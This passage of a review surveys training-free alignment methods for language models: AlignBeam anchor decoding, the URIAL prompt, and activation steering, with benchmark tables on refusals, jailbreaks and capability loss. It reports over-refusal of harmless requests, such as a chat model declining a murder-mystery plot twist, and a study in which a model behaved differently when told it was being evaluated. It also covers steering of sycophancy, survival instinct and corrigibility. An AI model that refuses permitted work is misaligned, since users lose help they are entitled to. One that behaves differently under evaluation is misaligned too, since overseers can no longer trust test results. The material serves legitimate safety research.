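| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general) | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

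These figures count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Chawla and colleagues consider this conservative, because models can decline without using any of them. With a Llama model as the anchor, only 7.1% of answers on AdvBench contained one of the phrases, although a separate judge model rated 99.6% of the answers harmless. The count can also be too high, because it includes answers that apologise and then comply. The mathematics model did this so often that it needed 20 mixed tokens instead of six, and even then it still sometimes complied after apologising.

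The gains on plain requests are smaller when judge models score the answers. The share of harmless answers rises from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench. Part of the difference is because base models often produce gibberish, which is harmless but isn't a refusal.

The anchor's safety training accounts for only part of the improvement. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with the base model it was trained from, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, up from 17.5% without AlignBeam. One possible reason is that recent Qwen base models already tend to refuse such requests. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% on its own.

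### The failure on disguised requests

On WildJailbreak the average gain was 1.5 points, and the finance model's refusal rate fell by 9.5 points. The paper attributes the fall to polite refusals that the phrase list misses, and says judge ratings confirm that the model became safer. Its own figures contradict the second claim, since the judge rated 43.2% of the finance model's answers correct before AlignBeam and 41.4% after.

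Models that already had safety training lost more. By the judge's ratings, AlignBeam lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on WildJailbreak from 62.2% to 52.0%, and that of a version trained further on wealth-management conversations from 81.4% to 62.9%. Chawla and colleagues suggest that mixing disrupts the model's own processing of long prompts.

The paper attributes the weak results on WildJailbreak to mixing only a short opening of each answer, since the harmful part may come later. The anchor may also fail to recognise disguised requests, in which case mixing more tokens would not help. The losses in the already aligned models fit this second explanation, because a small anchor that misses a disguise could push a target model that detects it towards compliance. The paper tests different mixing depths on AdvBench, HarmBench and Sorry-Bench, but not on WildJailbreak, so these tests cannot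 separate the two explanations.

Conventional training scores higher than AlignBeam on all three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model, scores 99.8% on AdvBench and 95.2% on HarmBench by the judges' ratings, close to the 98.3% and 91.6% of the base model with AlignBeam. On WildJailbreak it scores about twice as high, 62.2% against 30.1%. It also doesn't need a second model.

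### Ability, over-refusal and delay

Chawla and colleagues report that AlignBeam lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The mathematics model fell from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, a difference of about five of the 1,319 problems, and the medical model fell from 13.1% to 12.7% on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

These scores come from a different configuration than the refusals. The safety tests used three candidates and the judge. The accuracy tests used one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the anchor, which presumably made refusals less likely. A hospital would need to know in advance which questions were harmful to choose the right configuration for each one.

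The medical result is uninformative for another reason. Random guessing would score 20% on a five-option multiple-choice test, so a model that scores 13.1% has very little measured ability to lose. The paper also describes the scoring inconsistently, as multiple-choice accuracy in some places and as similarity to a doctor's written reply in others.

Still, a small loss on mathematics is plausible. The target writes everything after the opening, so its arithmetic should hold up unless the opening turns into a refusal. The target is more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse asking for the maximum dose of a sedative. With AlignBeam, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on such questions rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10% to 26% on the harmless part of JailbreakBench.

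The increase in refusals from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest is harder to interpret. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a model that refused exactly the right prompts would refuse 44% of them. The paper's accuracy score, which accounts for whether each prompt is safe, rose from 23.6% to 38.7%. A separate run with the same settings produced a refusal rate of 24.4% instead of 40.0%, which makes the figure less reliable. The doubling on OR-Bench-Hard is better evidence of coverage loss.

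Over-refusal depends heavily on the anchor. With a half-billion-parameter anchor, Qwen2.5-7B-Base refused 78.9% of XSTest prompts. Even if those refusals included every unsafe prompt, they also included at least 155 of the 250 safe ones. A 7-billion-parameter anchor lowered the total to 40.0%, so using a smaller anchor to save computation can mean that users with harmless questions are refused more often.

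With three candidates, AlignBeam takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the target alone. With one candidate and three mixed tokens, it takes about twice as long, and Chawla and colleagues estimate that this keeps about 80% of the safety gain. Another of their experiments suggests that the slower setting adds even less safety than that estimate implies. When they ignored the judge and returned the candidate with the highest mixed score, refusals rose slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 79.6% to 81.4% on HarmBench. The judge reduced refusals on XSTest from 46.4% to 40.0%, but that total doesn't show how many of the avoided refusals would have been mistakes.

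### Simpler defences

Chawla and colleagues also tried three simpler defences on Llama-3.1-8B: a prompt asking for safe behaviour, a fixed refusal at the start of each answer, and Llama Guard, a classifier that labels requests or answers as unsafe. The last column gives the delay as a multiple of the unguided model's time, measured on one or two base models.

| Defence | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Harmless refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless refused, JailbreakBench | Time |
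|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10% | 1 |
| Safety prompt | 15.6% | 10.2% | 14.7% | 10% | Not reported |
| Fixed refusal prefix | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 29% | 2.4–3.2 |
| Llama Guard on requests | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.5% | 38% | 4.1–6.0 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% | 39% | 3.9–5.5 |
| AlignBeam, K = 3 | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26% | 4.6–6.6 |

The safety prompt slightly reduced refusals of harmful requests, which is less surprising for a base model that has never learned to follow instructions. Llama Guard caught more harmful requests than AlignBeam but blocked more harmless ones. Its delay looks inflated because Chawla and colleagues ran it in the same three-candidate setup. A filter on requests needs to run only once, before the model writes anything.

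The fixed prefix is a stronger alternative to AlignBeam than the paper suggests. With the prefix, the model refused more harmful requests than with AlignBeam and took about half as long, while over-refusal was only one to three points higher. However, the prefix began "I cannot comply", which contains one of the 22 phrases counted as refusals, so every answer should have been scored as a refusal. The researchers presumably scored only the text after the prefix. Users would see the prefix on every reply, even to harmless questions, unless the company hid it. AlignBeam has the advantage of using the anchor's probabilities to determine whether a reply begins with a refusal.

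### How deep the borrowed safety goes

Mixing saves computation because safety training acts so early in the response. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B refused 30.4% of requests when AlignBeam mixed only the first token, 92.7% when it mixed three, and 97.3% when it mixed twenty. Going from three to twenty tokens also raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 22.7% to 32.4%, so the extra tokens added more over-refusal than protection.

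The same concentration makes the protection easy to lose. Once an answer has started without a refusal, an aligned model's later probabilities are close to those of a base model. If the anchor has this weakness, mixing in its probabilities adds little safety halfway through an answer, however long the mixing continues. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described such shallow alignment as typical of current models.

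Training can make safety extend deeper into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* still intervenes early, but it trains the model to assess the request and record an explicit decision before answering, instead of relying on a refusal phrase.

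At inference time, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's activations there. These activations separate harmful text from harmless text much more clearly than the activations at ordinary words do. The method requires a model with its own safety training, which many of AlignBeam's specialists have lost. Protecting them beyond the opening of an answer would require an anchor whose safety training still works later in the answer, and someone would have to pay to train it.

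## Aligning a base model with examples in the prompt

URIAL makes a base model behave like an assistant without any training or a second model to guide it (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, December 2023). It puts the same 671 words before every user's question. On the researchers' own test, two of three base models using URIAL scored higher than the versions their developers had trained as assistants. In later tests on stronger models, training mostly worked better.

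### How the prompt works

A base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so URIAL puts the question at the end of a longer prompt. The prompt begins with instructions describing a helpful, honest assistant that may decline controversial requests, followed by three example questions with answers. In one, someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities. Another answer explains how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third lists types of renewable energy. Both of these answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list and end by offering further help. The user's question comes next, with a space for the answer, and the most natural continuation is a fourth answer in the same style.

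The examples matter more than the instructions. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested parts of the prompt on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. Removing the instructions made no clear difference to the score of the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2. Deleting the example questions but keeping their answers barely lowered its score, from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each question with the answer to a different one lowered the score to 5.04, well below the 6.52 the model scored with no examples. This may help explain why a prompt that only asked for safe behaviour failed in the AlignBeam tests.

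### Does alignment training mostly change style?

The idea for URIAL came from comparing base and aligned models one token at a time. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the aligned model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. When asked who created Superman, for example, the aligned model mentioned "two American comic book artists". The base model ranked "artists" third with a probability of 13%, behind "writers" (58%) and "cre" (16%), presumably the start of "creators".

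| Base model's rank for the aligned model's token | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

Tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower mostly conveyed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Most of the factual content came from tokens that the base model also ranked first. The differences shrank as answers went on. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use.

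The comparison overstates the base model's ability, because at every position the base model continues text that the aligned model wrote. In a 250-token answer, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and a base model writing alone would depart from the aligned answer at the first of them, if not earlier.

A small share of changed tokens also doesn't prove that only style has changed. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the analysis on models trained for mathematics and reasoning. In one case, 78.9% of tokens still ranked first in the base model and 5.5% ranked fourth or lower. These results were similar to the chat model's, although the training was meant to improve problem-solving. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that gains in reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

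*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis measurable by estimating how short a program can be and still get a given score from a model. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or added weights it contains. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong results, but getting the best results from models that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level. These lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. URIAL's prompt is only a few kilobytes long, so it may fail to bring out abilities that a base model already has.

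### The scores from 2023

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. They used GPT-4 to rate the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT to rate the safety of the answers to the harmful ones. The table shows the average of all six ratings.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Developer's trained version |
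|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

People who compared 100 pairs of answers usually saw no difference. For Mistral-7B, they preferred URIAL in 20% of pairs and the trained version in 9%, and called the other 71% ties.

Two examples suggested that training had damaged the models. The trained Mistral model said that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because it might cause harm. The base model with URIAL gave ten suggestions, and GPT-4 gave them full marks on all five qualities. But five of the ten followed the same pattern, in which the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a witness, a suspect, a minor character or the like. GPT-4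 seems to have rewarded the format more than the ideas.

Lin and colleagues did not measure forgetting systematically, but they cite an earlier experiment in which training Llama-13B on one instruction dataset lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. The 2026 OpenAI experiment suggests that training doesn't have to cause such a large loss of capability.

### Stronger models widened the gap

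Zhao and colleagues extended the comparison to newer models and to conversations with a follow-up question. These models are now old too, but their MT-Bench scores show how the gap changed.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
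| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the trained version only on first answers, and only with two models from the original study. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, URIAL's score for first answers rose by 0.1, while the trained version's rose by 1.6. Better post-training probably explains much of the difference, so URIAL's early success was partly due to the weakness of the trained models it was compared with in 2023. GPT-4's score may be inflated because GPT-4 was also the judge.

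The follow-up scores are probably low because every example ends after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-exchange examples and a label separating them from the originals raised it to 6.71, still a point below the trained version.

### The role of decoding settings

Part of URIAL's apparent success came from how the program picked tokens. URIAL's published settings penalized repeated tokens and used a temperature of zero, which removes randomness by always choosing the most probable token. With the same settings but no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 for first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL, so the examples added only about 0.4 points.

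The bare base model did much worse at higher temperatures. URIAL still did well under most settings, but not with fully random sampling at temperature 1. The trained model did about equally well at every setting. This benefit of training doesn't show up in the token rankings, because training could raise a token's probability from 40% to 95% without changing its rank. Random sampling would then pick a wrong token far less often.

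### More examples and better ones

Llama-3.1-8B's context window can hold more than 200 examples, which leaves room to try closing the gap by adding more. Zhao and colleagues drew examples from SkillMix, a high-quality instruction dataset. First answers improved up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then stopped improving. Follow-up answers got worse as examples were added and eventually fell below those of the base model with no prompt.

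Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one that most improved the MT-Bench score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for first answers from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81. But MT-Bench has 80 questions, so finding the fourth example alone meant generating and judging about 8,000 answers. Some of the gain was also specific to MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of instruction following, the fourth example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

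The developers' own versions had far more training data than any prompt can hold. Prompting compared much more favorably when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on the same few examples they used in the prompt. For first answers, prompting and fine-tuning were about equal on Mistral with up to 50 examples. On Llama, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning gave better follow-up answers on both models. Someone with twenty good examples and a service that answers single questions could therefore reasonably skip fine-tuning.

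### What a fixed prompt costs

URIAL's standard prompt is 1,011 tokens long, while Mistral's answers averaged 186 words, or roughly 280 tokens. Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, so without any shortcut, reading the prompt would take about 3.6 times as much computation as writing an average answer. The delay would grow by less, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one by one.

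Caching removes most of this computation. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a fixed opening always produces the same ones. The program can compute them once, store them and reuse them for every user. Over 10,000 requests, this cuts the amount of fixed text the model has to process from about ten million tokens to 1,011. The stored activations still take up memory, and the model has to use them for each new token, which adds a small amount of computation to every answer.

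Choosing new examples for each question prevents this saving. Lin and colleagues tried it by searching 800,000 question-answer pairs for the closest matches. Llama-2-7B scored higher with URIAL's fixed examples, averaging 4.33, than with the matched ones, averaging 3.72.

Caching doesn't free space in the context window. The prompt fills a quarter of a 4,096-token window, the size Pan and colleagues give for Llama-2-13B, but less than 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,000 tokens. Small windows still cause trouble for longer prompts. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) put 24 examples in the prompt for EuroLLM-1.7B, which has a 4,096-token window, and every rating except safety collapsed.

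URIAL also uses more computation when the model fails to end its answer. With URIAL, 13.4% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers ran on until they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with none from the trained version. Those failures alone add an average of about 270 tokens per request, as much as an ordinary answer. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B was only 1.9%, so a developer who chooses a small model to save computation may lose part of the saving to answers that run on.

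### Safety from a single refusal

Because base models have no refusal training, URIAL relies heavily on its one example of a refusal. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) rewrote and recombined examples to see which features helped. Replacing the refusal with another informative answer lowered Llama-2-7B's safety rating from 4.45 to 2.81 out of 5, and Mistral-7B's from 4.89 to 4.13. The same change raised both models' overall MT-Bench scores by about 0.2 points out of 10. The refusal example therefore seems to carry a small alignment tax, though part of the gain may come from having another informative example.

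Even with a refusal example, the base model OLMo-7B scored only 2.7 for safety with both URIAL and the rewritten prompt. Hua and colleagues had to cut some of the rewritten examples short to fit the model's input limit.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen tested URIAL on Llama 3 models in several languages, translating the examples into each one. They also tested Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Basque. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. They averaged five ratings to score quality and used 200 harmful requests to measure safety.

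| Model and language | Quality: no examples / URIAL / trained | Safety: no examples / URIAL / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 3.45 / 3.85 / 4.62 | 1.95 / 4.79 / 4.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 3.10 / 3.75 / 4.45 | 2.14 / 4.88 / 4.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 3.25 / 3.79 / 4.47 | 2.28 / 3.69 / 4.93 |
| Latxa 8B, Basque | 2.98 / 3.99 / 4.57 | 3.13 / 4.39 / 4.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 1.99 / 2.70 / 4.20 | 2.39 / 3.51 / 4.53 |

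For Llama 3.1 8B in English, the prompt closed about a third of the gap in quality and nearly all of the gap in safety. The Spanish result shows that this safety can be brittle. If every answer had received either a 1 or a 5, a rating of 4.79 would mean that about one answer in nineteen was unsafe, and a rating of 3.69 would mean about one in three. Using 12 examples raised the Spanish safety rating to 4.85 but made the model less consistent about answering in Spanish.

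All these harmful requests were fairly direct. Jailbreaks are harder to resist, and a base model has no safety training, so URIAL would probably get lower safety ratings against them.

### Few tests on newer base models

Few researchers have tested URIAL on base models newer than Llama 3.1, and even fewer have measured both jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. Recent studies of training show the results a prompt would have to match. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base models in several ways and tested them on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several kinds of jailbreak. They measured over-refusal on the harmless questions in XSTest.

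| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless questions refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference training | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to reason about harm | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 33.3% | 17.2% |

Preference training made Llama refuse about a third of the harmless questions, so a base model with a prompt could answer more of them, even if it stopped fewer attacks. Gemma's training caused almost no such refusals, which leaves a prompt much less to improve on, although the trained Gemma still gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the more varied jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The base models also differed greatly in how safe they were to begin with, so if Qwen3-8B looked safe with URIAL, its pre-training might explain much of the result.

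Results from any single prompt are also uncertain, because base models are very sensitive to wording. For this reason, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) averages its base-model results over several prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the base version of Olmo-3-7B refused less often when the prompt described the exchange as a safety evaluation than when it described real use. The trained version showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested a prompted base model with only one of these descriptions could therefore misjudge how it would behave with real users.

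## Steering activations within a limit on capability loss

A prompt like URIAL's changes a model's activations indirectly, through the text the model reads. Activation steering edits them directly while the model writes, and takes almost no extra time. The main risk is capability loss. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest steering that would lower four models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and common sense by at most three percentage points. With that steering, their scores in primary-school mathematics fell by about ten points on average.

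### Adding a direction

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a simple and widely used form of steering. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions that have two answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The program runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end. It records the activation at that letter in one of the model's layers, the stages through which every token passes. It then averages the differences:

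$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for question $i$ with the sycophantic answer and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation with the other answer. When the model later answers a user, the program adds $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ at the chosen layer for every token after the user's prompt. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

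An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. With two numbers and two questions, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Average | – | – | (2, 0.5) |

Suppose the activation for a new question is (3, 2). Setting $\alpha = -1$ moves it to (1, 1.5), close to the activations for the answers that weren't sycophantic. Setting $\alpha = -4$ moves it to (−5, 0), far from anything in the table. Steering changes the second number as well as the first, so if the model also uses the second number to keep track of a sum, steering against sycophancy will disturb its arithmetic.

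Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat about eating only dessert at every meal. They got a reply calling this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector at double strength, and a reply that the model couldn't recommend such a diet when they subtracted the vector.

Steering adds very little computation because the program only adds one list of numbers per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 4,096 additions, compared with about 16 billion operations to run the model's own weights. Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector for a model in less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning that model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

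### What happens as steering gets stronger

Training teaches a model's later layers to handle the activations that its earlier layers produce from text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a steered activation has zero probability of matching one that any prompt could produce. The theorem applies even to weak steering, which often does little harm, so the harm must also depend on how far the steered activation is from those that prompts can produce.

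One possible explanation, proposed in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), is that activations sit in separate basins. In this account, later layers pull a slightly displaced activation back into its own basin, and steering works by moving it into another one. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) instead attributes the loss of capability to changes in attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. The steering methods in that study redirected attention to different words. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the gain in the target behaviour and the loss of general usefulness as two curves that depend on steering strength.

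The loss can also be sudden. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used CAA to make four models reason for longer or shorter. Steering lengthened answers gradually up to a point. Qwen2.5-7B's typical answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens, but with stronger steering some answers never ended. Steering in the other direction shortened answers by at most 12 to 30%, and when it was made one step stronger, the models returned nothing.

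The usable range of $\alpha$ differed greatly between models. Mistral-7B worked reliably only between −4 and 4, while Qwen still worked at −40 and 40, probably in part because its activations are about 25 times as large. So a developer can't copy a setting from one model to another. Outside the usable range, the overhead isn't negligible, because an answer that runs to the limit of 2,048 tokens takes about ten times as much computing as one of 203.

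### The strongest steering within a limit

Raj's protocol searches for a steering strength within a set limit on capability loss. Raj tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The seven target behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making things up), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. Raj tried to both strengthen and weaken each behaviour in each model, for 56 cases in total.

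For each case, Raj built the vector from one set of questions and used a second set to find the layer where steering had the most effect. This was near the middle layer in three models and somewhat later in Qwen. At the chosen layer, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A strength passed a three-point limit only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that change was no worse than −3 points on all three tests. Of the strengths that passed, Raj kept the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. If none was both useful and within the limit, Raj used no steering.

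Raj then tested the same settings on new questions without adjusting them. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour as intended and stayed within the limit.

| Limit | Cases with any steering | Behaviour still changed | Still within the limit | Both | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | Not reported | Not reported | 43 | 76.8% |

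Of all 56 cases, 16% had usable steering under the one-point limit, 71% under the three-point limit and 77% under the five-point limit. Across the settings Raj selected, steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length changed it by about 0.1 points, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

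Raj acknowledges that the poor result at the one-point limit may partly reflect the small size of the tests. Suppose steering changes 60 of 1,500 MMLU answers, 30 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The score stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is just over one point below zero, so the setting fails. The results also varied between models, with 12 of Qwen's 14 settings passing at the three-point limit and 8 of Mistral's 14.

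Finding a safe setting takes far more computation than building a vector. For one behaviour in one model, Raj's search tested eight strengths on 4,418 questions each, or about 35,000 questions in all. The developer has to run this search once for each new model or behaviour.

### Losses on tests outside the limit

Raj then gave the models two tests that had not been used to choose the steering strength. At the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63% on a set of Wikipedia articles, which means the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about 6% in relative terms. Both losses tended to be larger where the steering was stronger relative to the model's own activations, and this relationship was very strong for perplexity.

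The mathematics result is less certain than the average suggests because Raj used only 64 problems. Each problem counts for 1.6 points, so the average loss of ten points is six or seven problems. In 14 of the 56 cases, the loss was too large to attribute to chance. In the other 42, the confidence interval included zero, but 64 problems are too few to rule out a substantial loss. Averaging over 56 cases makes the overall result more reliable, but every case used the same problems, so an unrepresentative set would affect them all. Even so, an average loss this far above the three-point limit is strong evidence that the limit protected only the abilities used to measure it.

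Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage because the model writes very little. Bhandari and Wade steered only the newest token at each step, so a model answering an MMLU question was steered only once. Its score stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they also steered every token of the question, the score fell from 80% to 36%. A written solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, with steering applied to each new token as the model builds on the earlier ones.

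Raj's program also starts steering where the answer starts, so its MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores probably reflect only a small amount of steering. HellaSwag scores whole continuations, and in three of the four models it was often the test that limited steering strength. If the limit on capability loss had also covered some written mathematics, it would presumably have led to weaker steering.

Bhandari and Wade switched to 200 GSM8K problems for their main measurements and found a smaller loss. Steering three models toward a more positive or negative tone, usually at half the maximum effect, lowered their scores by 2 to 5 points. The study's rules excluded any setting that lowered scores by more than 10 points, but every case passed, so this didn't hide larger losses. For comparison, compressing Mistral's weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, lowered its score by 18 points before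 any steering.

Other researchers have reported that steering does little damage, but they mostly tested short answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5%. *YaPO* (2026) steered models towards the norms of particular cultures and found that their MMLU scores changed little. These results are good evidence that moderate steering leaves factual recall intact, but weaker evidence that it preserves long reasoning.

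Steering text that needs no correction can reduce even factual recall. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that intervenes only when an activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. The method largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's abilities when used to make the model more compassionate, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when used to make it more honest. The score dropped because neutral text fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method kept correcting it.

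### From choosing answers to writing them

Multiple-choice questions can also exaggerate how well steering works. Raj asked the steered models 24 open-ended questions per behaviour and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered. For sycophancy, the average rating moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added.

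For hallucination, however, the AI judge's average rating rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so subtracting the vector to make a model more truthful would have slightly increased hallucination. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, by contrast, steering moved the answers the right way in seven of eight cases. The difference of 0.2 is small, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones, but the ratings showed no sign of the intended improvement.

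With the hallucination vector added, Llama-3.1-8B also failed to finish its answers to 5 of the 24 questions, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded these questions before judging, so the ratings don't include the worst failures. Refusal vectors also had problems, but these matter more for safety than for capability.

Changing the subject also weakens the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the typical vector kept less than half of that effect on the new subject. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence of similar problems when prompts are slightly reworded. Even among prompts like those used to build the vector, steering strongly affects some, doesn't affect others,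 and has the opposite of the intended effect on a few.

### Steering compared with asking

A developer can often get the behaviour by writing an instruction. Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, on Llama-2-13B-chat. The table shows the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour when each method pushes in the direction a developer would probably want. The last column shows how the same steering, measured one layer later, changed the model's MMLU score, which was 63% without steering.

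| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both | MMLU with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (less) | 63% | 60% | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Hallucination (less) | 54% | 47% | 42% | 42% | 57% |
| Survival instinct (less) | 35% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 59% |
| Myopic reward (less) | 49% | 43% | 44% | 41% | 61% |
| Corrigibility (more) | 57% | 79% | 83% | 93% | 64% |

Steering beat the prompt on sycophancy and hallucination, and combining the two worked much better than either alone on corrigibility. On survival instinct and myopic reward, the prompt alone did slightly better than steering.

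Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect on MMLU as minimal, but their version of the test makes losses look small. It offers two options instead of four, so guessing gives 50%, and the unsteered model scored only 13 points higher. Steering against hallucination removed 6 of those 13 points. They sampled 570 questions and didn't test how the prompts affected MMLU scores, so their results don't show whether steering or prompting gave the better trade-off.

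### SteerScope: 23 methods and 15 measures

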